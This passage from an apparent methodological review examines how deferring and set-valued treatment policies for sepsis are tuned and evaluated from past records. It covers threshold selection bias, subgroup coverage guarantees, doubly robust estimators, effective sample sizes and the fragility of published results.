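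In Lee and colleagues' data, the two states where the policy opposed usual practice made up 5.5 per cent of test days but affected 2,152 of 6,805 stays, or 32 per cent. Stays averaged 7.9 recorded days, so about 36 per cent would be affected if those days were spread independently across stays, and 5.5 per cent if they were completely clustered. The observed figure is close to the first, so these patients evidently moved between states from day to day. Four-hour blocks in intensive care would probably show more clustering, since a patient's condition has less time to change between decisions.

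### Why the best-looking threshold may be a lucky one

Choosing the threshold with the highest estimated value favours thresholds whose estimates are too high by chance. If 20 thresholds were equally good and their estimates had independent errors, the chosen threshold's estimate would be about 1.9 standard errors too high. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their recommendations, so their errors are similar, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

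The errors are also larger for policies that often depart from usual care. Suppose a researcher compares three thresholds, with gains measured in extra survivors per 100 patients and independent errors:

| Threshold | True gain | Standard error | Chance of having the highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, rarely makes recommendations | 0.5 | 0.3 | 48% |
| Moderate | 0 | 1 | 24% |
| Loose, always makes recommendations | −1 | 3 | 28% |

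Only the loose threshold is harmful, yet it ranks first more than a quarter of the time. When it does, it appears to save about 2.5 extra patients per 100 but would actually cause one extra death per 100.

Lee and colleagues compared their full method, which averages results over ten random divisions of the development data, with simpler versions. When they used a single division and a single definition of the states, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5 per cent on the test patients, compared with 6.2 per cent for clinicians and 5.7 per cent for the full method. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because it sets the worst of several possible policies against the one that the full method selected.

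Choosing the best policy by its score on the test patients causes the same problem. Gutman and colleagues compared 14 policies, including simple baselines, on their test data, and their figures highlight the two learned policies that scored highest. The better of the two beat clinicians in 99.7 per cent of resampled test sets, which is hard to attribute to selection alone. But it beat the runner-up in only 70 per cent, so it may well have ranked first by luck.

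### A procedure fixed in advance

A hospital can limit this problem by deciding what it will accept before it sees any estimated values:

1. Fix the greatest tolerable harm and the greatest review burden. For example, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval must not fall more than one survivor per 100 below the clinicians' result, and clinicians must see no more than one recommendation per patient per day.
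2. Set aside a group of test patients, then divide the rest into training and validation groups. All the decisions from one patient must stay in the same group.
3. Try the whole range of thresholds on the validation patients, and repeat this with several random divisions.
4. Discard every threshold that breaks either limit, and choose among the others by a rule written down beforehand.
5. Publish the whole curve, with coverage per decision and per patient, the share of recommendations that change treatment, and the estimated gain over clinicians in the same patients.
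6. Test the chosen threshold once on the patients set aside.

In the example with three thresholds, the strict one would meet the harm limit almost every time, the moderate one about 17 per cent of the time and the loose one 2.5 per cent.

Existing studies follow parts of this procedure. Gutman and colleagues advise researchers to vary the permitted uncertainty and examine the share of patients deferred and the estimated value for the rest. They add that researchers need not require 95 per cent confidence, since accepting more uncertainty means losing fewer recommendations. Joshi and colleagues plotted value against deferral frequency while varying c. Lee and colleagues chose their settings on patients admitted from 2015 to 2018 and tested the final policy on those admitted in 2019, which also checks whether it still works after a year of changes in patients and practice. However, they did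 not start from a limit on harm.

The final test is valid only once. If the result is disappointing and the researchers try another threshold, they have used the test patients for validation, and the new threshold needs a test on patients from another year or hospital.

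## Does deferral fall on poorly represented patients?

Two policies with the same deferral rate can defer for entirely different patients. One may defer when the records contain few similar cases. The other may defer for common, stable patients whose treatment options are about equally good, but give a firm recommendation to someone whose case is nearly unique.

### Rare physiology, rare treatments and small groups

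Some patients have unusual physiology, such as a very low temperature with a slow heart rate and high lactate. Few recorded patients resemble them, so the records provide little evidence about any treatment. A policy that requires a minimum number of similar cases for each treatment will defer on these patients, because no treatment meets the minimum.

Other patients are well represented in the data, but a treatment that might suit them is rare. Suppose 490 of 500 similar patients received fluid or norepinephrine and ten received a different drug. A policy that requires a minimum number of cases per treatment excludes that drug but can still recommend fluid. A policy that uses confidence bounds keeps the drug as an option because its results are too uncertain to rule it out.

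A patient can also belong to a small demographic group and have perfectly ordinary readings. If the group responds to treatment like everyone else, its size doesn't matter. If it responds differently, a policy that compares only readings will apply the majority's results to it. None of the rules reacts to this unless the group is one of the characteristics used to compare patients. (Women are not a small group in the usual sepsis data. They made up 44 per cent of the patients studied by Tang and colleagues.)

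### What makes each rule defer

| Rule | What widens the set or leads to deferral | Effect of having few similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal margin | Small differences in estimated value | None directly |
| Dead-end flags | No estimated risk above the threshold | None directly |
| Resampling test | Small differences relative to chance error | Partial |
| Confidence bounds | Few cases, random outcomes or small differences | Wider sets |
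| Conformal treatment sets | Small differences in estimated outcome | None directly |
| Minimum count | Too few cases of the treatments that did well | Deferral |
| Limit on epistemic uncertainty | Model versions that disagree about a value | Usually deferral |
| Deferral in unimportant states | Small effects of treatment | None directly |
| Sequential learning to defer | A good chance that the clinician will do better | Depends on the threshold |
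| Bounds for hidden information | Treatments that hidden information could reverse | None directly |

Only the minimum count, the confidence bounds and the limit on epistemic uncertainty should closely reflect how much data is available. A near-optimal margin can even leave clinicians less choice where data are scarce. When no treatment in a state had at least five cases, Tang and colleagues fell back on the most common one, so a state with very little data would get a single recommendation.

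Liu and colleagues expected their resampling method to leave more options open when the value of the recommended treatment was uncertain. It does if one treatment is really better, because the test needs data to detect the difference. But if two treatments are equally good, the test rejects one of them just as often with 20 patients per treatment as with 2,000, because the gap needed for rejection shrinks at the same rate as the chance error.

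Policies that use confidence bounds also defer more often for patients with an uncertain outlook, even if the records represent them as well as other patients. With 100 patients on a treatment, a 90 per cent confidence interval extends about 8 percentage points either side of the estimate if 60 per cent survive, but less than 4 points if 95 per cent survive. A group with 60 per cent survival would need about 500 patients to get an interval as narrow as the healthier group's.

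Models can disagree about values or about which treatment to give, and a deferral rule can select different patients depending on which disagreement it uses. In the sepsis study by Nanayakkara and colleagues, uncertainty about values rose as patients deteriorated, so a rule based on it would defer for sick patients in rare conditions. The networks also disagreed about whether to give fluids to survivors in less risky states, where the treatments had similar values. A rule based on that disagreement would often defer for healthier patients.

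Sequential learning to defer depends on how well the clinician is likely to do, so it does not necessarily defer more often for patients who are poorly represented in the data. In the two examples from Joshi and colleagues, limited data accounted for very little of the uncertainty.

### Why sicker patients get narrower sets

A relative margin narrows the sets of sicker patients by construction. At ζ = 0.05, the permitted loss is 4.5 points when the best value is 90, but 1 point when it is 20. The rule breaks down when the best value is negative, and a policy that then falls back on the best treatment recommends only one treatment for the patients with the worst outlook.

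Probably few states have negative values. In the model of Nanayakkara and colleagues, which scored survival as 15 and death as −15, the best value was at least 5 in 89 per cent of states. That corresponds to at least a two-in-three chance of survival, if we ignore the smaller rewards along the way. The shrinking margin at positive values affects many more patients.

It could explain much of the pattern that Tang and colleagues found, in which healthier states had larger sets. Suppose two treatments are equally good and 200 patients received each. The policy lists both if their observed survival rates are close enough. A rough calculation gives these chances:

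| Margin | 95% survive | 60% survive |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the best value, death scored as −100 | 70% | 12% |
| 5% of the best value, death scored as 0 | 97% | 49% |
| Fixed at two percentage points of survival | 70% | 35% |

The treatments are truly tied in both groups, but under the study's scoring the policy would detect the tie nearly six times as often in the healthier patients. With the fixed margin, it would still do so twice as often, because chance has more effect on the sicker patients' survival rates, which are near 60 per cent.

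Tang and colleagues' explanation, that treatment matters less in stable patients, may still be right. Nanayakkara and colleagues also found that treatments had similar values in healthier states. Their policy made a new decision every hour, so a mistake in a stable patient was easy to reverse an hour later, but a mistake in a critical patient could be irreversible. Repeating the set-size comparison with a fixed margin and equal numbers of patients per treatment would help distinguish between the explanations.

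Liu and colleagues note that patients in septic shock make up only a small part of the records, although they receive most of the vasopressors. Whatever the cause, a relative margin therefore tends to give narrower sets to a group with less data, which makes a small set a poor sign of confidence. Confidence bounds give such a group wider sets, so the same patient could get one option under a relative margin and five under confidence bounds.

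### Ten unusual patients among 500 common ones

A minimum count protects a rare patient only if the policy recognises that the patient is rare. Suppose a state contains 500 common patients and ten unusual ones who respond badly to fluid, and the policy cannot distinguish between them:

| Patients | Fluid: survived | Norepinephrine: survived |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 225 of 250 (90%) | 190 of 250 (76%) |
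| Unusual | 1 of 5 (20%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Together | 226 of 255 (89%) | 194 of 255 (76%) |

Both treatments easily pass a threshold of 50 patients, and survival with fluid is above the overall rate of 82 per cent, so Decision Points RL recommends fluid. The other rules also choose fluid, because norepinephrine is well outside a 5 per cent margin and the 90 per cent confidence intervals (about 85 to 92 per cent for fluid and 72 to 80 per cent for norepinephrine) don't overlap.

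The next unusual patient therefore receives a confident recommendation of fluid. If the survival rates in the table are the true ones, two in ten such patients would survive with fluid, eight in ten with norepinephrine, and five in ten under the clinicians' usual mix. If the ten unusual patients had their own state, the minimum count would trigger deferral, and the confidence bounds would keep both treatments because five patients on each are too few to show which is better.

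Raising the threshold from 50 to 250 would change nothing in this example. Ten times as many records of the same kind would only narrow the intervals and make the wrong recommendation look more certain. More records would help if researchers also used them to divide the state more finely.

This problem could arise in real sepsis data. Liu and colleagues point out that their clustering algorithm assigns an outlier to the nearest state even if most patients in that state are very different. They also filled in a missing reading with the population average if the patient had no earlier value, which makes a patient with few tests look more typical.

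One of their checks could help find such states. They compared the vasopressor doses that clinicians gave to patients with and without septic shock in the same state. When they clustered the ordinary readings, the typical doses differed greatly, so clinicians were distinguishing between patients whom the policy treated as identical. After they reweighted the readings, the doses were much more similar. But this check works only for groups that researchers can already identify, and only if clinicians treat them differently.

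Counting neighbours within a radius, as Sharma and colleagues do for low blood pressure, is safer than forcing every patient into a cluster, because a patient with a very unusual reading may have no neighbours, which leads to deferral. The method still fails if the patient differs in something important that the comparison leaves out, such as age or heart function.

Another approach is to check whether a patient is unfamiliar before making a recommendation. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, did this for a model that predicts sepsis rather than choosing a treatment. Their system, COMPOSER, labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" and makes no prediction for them. They developed and tested it on data from 515,720 patients in two American healthcare systems. The label also covers faulty and missing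 data, so it doesn't necessarily mean the patient's condition is rare. A similar check could catch the ten unusual patients only if their recorded readings looked different.

A confident error could also reduce the attention a patient gets. Festor and colleagues suggest that clinicians could concentrate on the patients with the highest uncertainty and leave the rest "under the care" of the AI. The unusual patients in the example above would then be among those left to the AI.

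### Measuring whether deferral is targeted

A simple test is to divide the deferral rate among the least represented patients by the overall deferral rate:

concentration ratio = deferral rate among the least represented / overall deferral rate

A ratio of 1 means that the policy defers as often for the least represented tenth of patients as for all patients. If it defers for 45 per cent of that tenth and 15 per cent of all patients, the ratio is 3.

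The highest possible ratio depends on the overall rate, because no group can have a deferral rate above 100 per cent. For the least represented tenth of decisions, the limits are:

| Overall deferral rate | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|
| 5% | 10 |
| 15%, as in the trauma study | 6.7 |
| 59%, as in the diuretic study | 1.7 |
| 95%, as in the low-blood-pressure study | 1.05 |

If a policy defers for 95 per cent of patients overall, always deferring for the least represented tenth would give it a score of only 1.05, barely above that of a policy that deferred at random. Such a high deferral rate therefore doesn't show whether the policy targets poorly represented patients.

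When a policy defers on most decisions, comparing how often it makes recommendations is more informative than comparing how often it defers. If it defers on 95 per cent of decisions overall and 99 per cent in the least represented tenth, the deferral rates differ by a factor of only 1.04, but the policy makes recommendations five times as often overall as in that tenth. The 1,000 test stays used by Sharma and colleagues contain roughly 58,000 decisions. Random deferral at the same overall rate would leave about 290 recommendations in the least represented tenth, compared with 58 in this example. That difference would be easy to detect unless a handful of patients supplied most of the decisions.

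Researchers also have to measure representation independently of the deferral rule. Decision Points RL always defers when a patient has fewer than 50 neighbours, so ranking patients by the same count would guarantee that deferral appears to fall on poorly represented patients. Better measures would count distinct patients instead of time points, or use characteristics that the policy ignores.

Even a high ratio may reflect something other than scarce data. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) gives an example from education, in which models predict pupils' answers and abstain in 20 per cent of cases. Abstention rates were 19 to 22 per cent for every gender category (a ratio of about 0.95 to 1.1), but 22 to 29 per cent for pupils in Years 9 to 11 (a ratio of 1.1 to 1.45). The paper attributes the higher rates to the difficulty of predicting older pupils' answers, and does not consider them unfair.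 In intensive care, the equivalent is severity of illness, so researchers should compare well and poorly represented patients who are about equally ill.

### What sepsis and intensive-care studies report

The main studies do not report enough to calculate this ratio. In their main texts, Tang and colleagues do not give set sizes by age, sex, ethnicity or number of similar patients, and Liu and colleagues do not give rejection rates for such groups. Sharma and colleagues report deferring more than 95 per cent of the time but do not say which patients made up the rest. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues, who studied a one-off decision outside intensive care, do not describe the 15 per cent of trauma patients for whom their policy deferred.

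Festor and colleagues provide the closest evidence on data density. They found high epistemic uncertainty only in less-visited states. If the visits are those of real patients, a policy that deferred above a high uncertainty limit would rarely defer in well-represented states, though it could still make recommendations in many rarely visited ones. The researchers set no such limit, so there is no deferral rate to compare.

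The evidence is mixed on how severity of illness affects deferral. A policy based on near-optimal margins would offer fewer treatment options for sicker patients, while one based on the uncertainty that Nanayakkara and colleagues measured would be more likely to defer for them.

The closest sepsis study on demographic groups is about treatment rather than deferral. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024) describes training a model to imitate the care given to one group of patients, then applying it to another group and measuring how far its choices differ from the care that group received. The comparisons cover gender, race and insurance. Researchers could apply the same approach to a deferring policy by training it with and without a group's records and checking which recommendations for that group change.

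### When abstention makes small groups worse off

Research on classifiers suggests that subgroup results are worth checking even when a policy defers often. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models that predict only when they are confident enough, using five image and text datasets in which a misleading pattern usually gives the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube. A model can learn to detect the tube and miss patients with untreated fluid, who most need the diagnosis.

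As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five data sets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group rose less or fell. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent and the second-worst group's from 77 to 95 per cent, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. In a set of celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

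Abstaining can lower a model's accuracy for a group when the model is confidently wrong about that group. Suppose it is right about 40 of 100 patients and wrong about 60, with high confidence in ten of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, it answers for only those 50 patients, and its accuracy falls from 40 to 20 per cent. The ten unusual sepsis patients are in a similar position, because the policy is confident for reasons that don't apply to them.

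Jones and colleagues compared each model with a reference that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread them without regard to group. The models did substantially worse than this reference on the worst-performing group. Training the models to perform about equally well in every group without abstaining largely solved the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy in all the groups. But that training requires knowing which group each case belongs to.

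Low confidence can also harm a group. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can widen existing disparities. The paper's rule withholds a prediction when its entropy is too high, so patients in these groups get less help from the system, which is a disadvantage if its advice is good. Entropy is highest when the model gives each answer the same probability, which can reflect random outcomes as well as a lack of data.

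*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports the problem in income data. When a model abstained based on uncertainty, its false-negative rate (the share of positive cases it misses) differed by 40 percentage points between white men and black women. A rule that also rejected predictions at high risk of unfairness reduced the largest gap between groups to 20 points, but improved accuracy slightly less.

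*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a rule that abstains only when the data contain enough evidence to reject both possible answers for a subgroup. Small subgroups rarely provide that much evidence, so the rule rarely abstains for them. That may be fair if a prediction brings a benefit, such as quick access to a service. It could be dangerous for treatment, because a subgroup of ten unusual patients would be too small to trigger deferral.

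A high concentration ratio could be good or bad for poorly represented patients. Deferral protects them if the policy's advice would have been wrong and the clinician does better, but disadvantages them if the advice would have helped. To tell which, researchers would have to compare outcomes under the policy's recommendations with outcomes under clinicians' decisions for patients in the same group, and the smallest groups have the least data for this.

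### Why an average guarantee can fail a subgroup

A set-valued policy may come with a guarantee that 90 per cent of its sets contain a best treatment. If this is an average over all patients, the rate can be much lower in a subgroup. Suppose the sets contain a best treatment for 92 per cent of common patients and 52 per cent of a rare group that makes up 5 per cent of the total. The average is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 52 = 90 per cent, so the policy still meets the guarantee.

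In general, if the permitted error rate is α and the subgroup's share of patients is q, the guarantee implies only that

coverage in the subgroup ≥ 1 − α/q

If a method guarantees that 90 per cent of treatment sets are correct across all patients, it guarantees only 80 per cent for a group that makes up half of the patients, and 50 per cent for a group that makes up a fifth. For a group of a tenth or less, the guarantee is zero, so every set could be wrong. The conformal treatment sets of Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues have this limitation. Their greatest-lower-bound method avoids it if the bounds are valid, but can't account for characteristics that the records omit.

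Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, tested a stronger coverage guarantee, which must hold separately for each recommended action. Their method sets a separate threshold for each action, while the older method they compared it with guarantees coverage only on average. They used chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses, not intensive-care treatments. For each X-ray, a model returns a set of diagnoses, and the policy picks the action (no treatment, antibiotics, quarantine or further tests) with the best worst-case score across that set.

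In a stress test, they made one action increasingly rare in the calibration data. The target was 95 per cent coverage:

| Share of calibration cases with the rare action | Older method: rare action | Older method: overall | New method: rare action | New method: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 87.1% | 95.3% | 92.7% | 94.6% |
| 1.0% | 87.1% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 87.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% | 94.5% |
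| 0.1% | 87.1% | 95.2% | 93.4% | 94.5% |

The older method met its 95 per cent target overall but missed it by about eight percentage points for the rare action. The new method closed most of that gap but remained slightly below the target.

The last row is hard to trust because the calibration set had about 2,100 images, so at 0.1 per cent only about two involved the rare action. Calibrating a group separately with ordinary conformal methods takes at least 19 cases to guarantee 95 per cent coverage without including every possible answer. The test also held the model's scores fixed and changed only how common the action was. This is easier than the usual situation in a hospital, where the model was also trained on few such cases.

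The new method's sets were also wide, averaging 3.4 of the four diagnoses. Its critical error rate was 0.35 per cent, compared with 3.99 per cent for the older method. Some of this safety came from something close to deferral, because the new method recommended further tests for 91 per cent of patients and the older method for 68 per cent. However, the new method recommended quarantine for 115 of the 4,234 test patients, while the older method never recommended it. A policy can satisfy an average guarantee by never choosing a rare action, and its error rate for that action is then undefined.

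A guarantee for each action still wouldn't protect the ten unusual patients in the sepsis example. The policy recommends fluid for all 510 patients in the state, and only 2 per cent of them are unusual. A 95 per cent guarantee for fluid recommendations could hold even if the advice was wrong for all ten.

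## How can past records show whether such a policy would help?

A coverage guarantee concerns what a set contains, but a patient's outcome depends on which treatment the clinician picks from it. The same set can lead to better or worse outcomes than usual care, so it has no defined value until researchers specify how the clinician will choose. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues do this with a choice function, which gives the probability that the clinician picks each treatment in the set, for each patient and set.

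### One set, three ways of choosing

Suppose the records contain 1,000 similar patients with one decision left, and a policy returns the first three treatments in this table:

| Treatment | Patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Small fluid dose | 200 | 80% |
| Moderate fluid dose | 150 | 86% |
| Low-dose norepinephrine | 50 | 74% |
| Anything outside the set | 600 | 75% |

Overall, 77.6 per cent of these patients survived. If clinicians always picked the worst treatment in the set, as Tang and colleagues assume, survival would be 74 per cent and the policy would do harm. Survival would be 80 per cent if they picked at random with equal chances, and 81.5 per cent if they kept their past preferences among the three treatments.

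Nobody knows the true choice function before clinicians use the policy. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues prove that random choice gives a lower bound if clinicians do at least as well as chance with every set. That condition is plausible but not certain. If 200 of the patients had received norepinephrine, 150 the small dose and 50 the moderate dose, past preferences would give 77.8 per cent, which is worse than random choice.

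The value under past preferences can also stay high when the set includes a dangerous option. Suppose the set also included a large fluid dose that only ten patients had received, five of whom survived. The value under past preferences would fall from 81.5 to 80.7 per cent, but under random choice it would fall to 72.5 per cent and under the worst choice to 50 per cent. A treatment that nobody has received does not affect the value under past preferences, even though sets built from confidence bounds keep such treatments. If seeing a treatment on the list makes clinicians more willing to use it, this value will be misleading. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues report values under both random choice and past preferences in most of their experiments.

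### The set-policy value and its estimator

For a one-off decision in which clinicians keep their past preferences, the set-policy value is

V(C) = E[Σ_{a ∈ C(X)} e(a|X) μ(X, a) / g_C(X)]

X is the patient's characteristics and C(X) is the set of treatments. The behaviour policy is e(a|X), and μ(X, a) is the average outcome of treatment a for patients with characteristics X. The denominator g_C(X) is the probability that clinicians gave any treatment in the set, which is 0.4 in the example. E is the average over patients.

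Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues estimate this value from n patients with

V̂ = (1/n) Σ_i [m̂(X_i) + (1{A_i ∈ C(X_i)} / ĝ_C(X_i)) × (Y_i − m̂(X_i))]

A_i is the treatment that patient i received, and Y_i is the outcome. m̂ is a model's prediction of the average outcome among similar patients who received a treatment in the set, and ĝ_C is the estimated probability of receiving one. 1{…} equals one if the patient's treatment was in the set and zero otherwise. The estimator starts with a prediction for every patient, then corrects it using the prediction errors in patients whose treatment was in the set.

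In the example, 326 of the 400 patients treated from within the set survived. If the model wrongly predicts 75 per cent survival, or 300 patients, the 26 extra survivors each count 2.5 times. This adds 65 survivors per 1,000 and brings the estimate to the correct 81.5 per cent. If the model correctly predicts 81.5 per cent but ĝ_C is wrong, the prediction errors cancel and the estimate is still correct. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust, because either of its two parts can be wrong as long as the other is right.

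If both parts are wrong, the remaining error for a given patient type is

((ĝ_C − g_C) / ĝ_C) × (m̂ − m)

where m is the true average. With a prediction of 75 per cent and a ĝ_C of 0.5 instead of 0.4, this is 0.2 × (−6.5), so the estimate is 1.3 percentage points too low. Multiplying two moderate errors gives a smaller one.

### When is the estimate sound?

The researchers must fix the sets in advance and fit m̂ and ĝ_C on patients who do not contribute to the final average. Otherwise the models may fit the chance results that they are supposed to correct. Researchers can also use cross-fitting, in which they divide the patients into groups and evaluate each group with models fitted on the others. For the usual confidence intervals to hold, the product of the two models' errors must also shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of patients, n, grows.

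Clinicians must have chosen treatments from the set often enough. The proof requires g_C to stay above some minimum because the weight 1/g_C becomes very large as g_C approaches zero. Each label must also refer to the same treatment every time, which is doubtful when one fluid level covers anything from 500 mL to a litre.

The hardest condition to meet is that the recorded characteristics include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Double robustness does not help if some are missing, because both models use the same incomplete records. In the earlier example of weakened hearts visible only on a scan, the evaluation would favour giving everyone fluid over deferring to clinicians, even though more patients survive when clinicians use the scan to decide.

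### Why sets are easier to evaluate than single treatments

If clinicians gave a treatment to 5 per cent of similar patients, each of those patients must stand in for 20. If they gave one of the treatments in a set to 40 per cent, each patient stands in for only 2.5. The weights also determine the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

where w_i is the weight of patient i. For the set of three treatments, the three ways of choosing give:

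| How clinicians choose | Survival | Weight per matching patient | Effective sample from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the worst treatment | 74% | 20 | 50 |
| At random | 80% | 1.7, 2.2 or 6.7 | 284 |
| As in the past | 81.5% | 2.5 | 400 |

Sets therefore have the full advantage only if clinicians are assumed to choose from them as they did in the past. If clinicians are assumed to choose at random, norepinephrine has a probability of one third. They actually used it for one patient in 20, so each of those patients gets a weight of 6.7. If clinicians are assumed to choose the worst treatment in the set, the estimate depends on only 50 patients and has a standard error of about six percentage points, compared with two under past preferences. Researchers must also estimate which treatment is worst, and the lowest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too low.

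Sets also reduce the effect of errors in the estimated behaviour policy. If clinicians chose a treatment 5 per cent of the time but a model estimates 2 per cent, the treatment's weight rises from 20 to 50. For a set that includes 40 per cent of clinicians' choices, underestimating that share by the same three percentage points raises the weight only from 2.5 to 2.7. Such errors are common. *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) found that neural networks gave very inaccurate treatment probabilities in sepsis data, while a simple method that counts similar patients was more accurate and led to better evaluations.

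### From one decision to a whole stay

Over a stay, the weights multiply:

w_i = Π_k π(a_k|s_k) / π_b(a_k|s_k)

Here π is the new policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and a_k and s_k are the treatment and the patient's state at decision k. The next table assumes independent decisions and past preferences, and shows how many of 1,000 patients would match at every decision:

| Share of past treatments in the set | 1 decision | 3 decisions | 18 decisions |
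|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 0.1 | Practically none |
| 40% | 400 | 64 | Practically none |
| 80% | 800 | 512 | 18 |
| 95% | 950 | 857 | 397 |

Recommending sets of treatments makes a sepsis policy much easier to evaluate from past records only if the sets include almost everything clinicians did, or if the policy leaves most decisions to clinicians.

Sun and Tang show how this affects real sepsis records. Their test set had about 2,750 stays, and survival scored 100. They capped the largest weights, but the effective sample was still small. These results are for policies learned and tested with the same block length, in the more stable of their two training set-ups:

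| Block length | Estimated value | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 |
| 2 hours | 95.2 | 81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 306 |

The clinicians' value was 94.1, which lies within the 95 per cent confidence interval of all four policies. Shorter blocks give a policy more decisions at which it can differ from clinicians, so the highest values are based on the fewest patients. In the other set-up, one policy scored 96.9 with an effective sample of about two. Since 94 per cent of all the patients survived, any two would probably both be survivors, so a policy can score highly just because hardly any patients match it. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample when they selected policies, but they had to choose the minimum by hand.

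### What softening changes

When a policy names one treatment, a single mismatch with the treatment actually given removes a patient from the evaluation. Researchers often avoid this by softening the policy. They might give 99 per cent of the probability to the recommended treatment and divide the remaining 1 per cent among the treatments in proportion to past use. If the policy recommends a set, they can divide the 99 per cent equally among its members, which is close to choosing from the set at random.

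Softening keeps every patient in the calculation but adds little information. If clinicians gave the recommended treatment 40 per cent of the time, patients who received it get a weight of about 2.5 and the others get 0.01. With 1,000 patients, softening raises the effective sample size only from 400 to 405.

Softening also changes the policy under evaluation. If the recommended treatment is given 99 per cent probability at each of 18 decisions, about one stay in six includes at least one decision that follows usual practice instead. Sun and Tang used 90 per cent, which raises the share to 85 per cent of stays. The estimate then describes a mixture of the new policy and usual care, so it understates both the harm of a bad policy and the benefit of a good one.

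When Pei and colleagues tested their sepsis policy at a second hospital, they mixed each new policy with a model of local clinicians' behaviour and adjusted the mixture to keep the weights within limits. The effective samples became much larger, but the estimated gain fell to 0.058 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.043 to 0.172. After mixing, even a policy that had chosen vasopressor doses at random scored 0.330 on their main estimate, the same as the clinicians. Because the evaluation couldn't separate random dosing from usual care, it provides little evidence about the other policies.

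### Policies that mostly defer

When a policy returns the full list for every patient, g_C equals 1 and the set always contains the treatment the patient received. The prediction m̂ then cancels out of the estimator, leaving the average recorded outcome. So a policy that always defers has exactly the clinicians' value and the largest possible effective sample, although it contributes nothing. Pei and colleagues got an effective sample of 500 out of 500 for their model of the clinicians, and point out that this follows from the arithmetic and does not validate the model.

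This result requires past preferences. Under random choice, full deferral would mean picking any of the 25 dose combinations with equal probability. In Pei and colleagues' main test, that policy scored 0.395 by fitted Q-evaluation, compared with 0.567 for the clinicians. (Fitted Q-evaluation uses no weights. It trains a model to predict the total reward under a policy, then averages the predictions for patients' first recorded states.)

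Full deferral is still a useful check on the evaluation methods, because the right answer is in the records. The mortality and average length of stay in Pei and colleagues' test group imply a discounted average of roughly 0.64 for the clinicians. The doubly robust estimate was reasonably close at 0.667, but fitted Q-evaluation was about 0.07 too low. This error is more than half the size of the 0.118 gain that fitted Q-evaluation gave for the new policy. The errors may partly cancel in the comparison, but the records can't show whether they do.

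A policy that rarely makes recommendations can also pass a safety test without being safe for the patients it affects. Suppose a policy for a one-off decision defers for 950 of 1,000 patients and recommends a treatment for the other 50. Clinicians gave that treatment to 20 of the 50, and the estimated gain from following the policy is four survivors per 100. If about 80 per cent of patients survive, the 95 per cent interval for those 50 runs from ten fewer survivors per 100 to 18 more. Averaged over all 1,000 patients, the gain is 0.2 survivors per 100, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.9. The policy would meet an overall limit of one lost survivor per 100, even though it might lead to ten more deaths per 100 affected patients. Researchers should therefore also report the result for affected patients and set a limit on harm for them.

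A sound comparison of past patients selects them using information from before the treatment decision, such as being in a state where the policy always recommends a change. Selecting patients by whether their clinician agreed with the policy can make it look beneficial when it is not. Suppose clinicians give fluid to 80 moderately ill patients, of whom 90 per cent survive, and norepinephrine to 20 sicker ones, of whom 60 per cent survive. A policy that recommends fluid for everyone will appear to save 30 lives per 100 when clinicians follow it, even if the two treatments are equally good for every patient. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) relates disagreement with a policy to patients' outcomes, and warns that the results are associations, not causal effects.

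Selecting whole stays by the states patients passed through is also risky. The main result of the diuretic study covers stays that reached either of two states at any time. Longer stays have more chances to reach those states, and different treatment earlier in a stay could change which patients reach them. Following patients only from their first entry into either state would avoid selecting them by what happened later.

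### How fragile are current estimates?

In the main result of Pei and colleagues, their policy scored 0.881 on the doubly robust estimate against 0.667 for the clinicians, a gain of 0.214 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured the policy. But the effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The researchers also capped 47 per cent of the weights for individual decisions, though removing the cap barely changed the estimate. The interval leaves out the uncertainty from retraining the models.

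A near-copy of the clinicians fared much worse. Pei and colleagues trained a second network to imitate clinicians. It had the same design as their model of the behaviour policy, but they started it from a different random point and made it favour common treatments slightly more. It should have scored about the same as the clinicians, but its doubly robust estimate was −0.48, with an interval from −0.82 to 0.90 and an effective sample size of 2.5, because small differences at each decision had multiplied over the stay. Fitted Q-evaluation gave a much more plausible 0.583. For a policy in the style of the AI Clinician, however, the two methods disagreed even on the sign, giving −0.52 and 0.65.

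Results also depend on choices made before the evaluation starts. *Position* (2024) reports that, in more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis data set, the performance of learned policies varied significantly with the evaluation measure and the definition of the problem, and random policies sometimes did better. Changing the reward also makes results harder to compare, because a score based on survival and one based on organ function are in different units.

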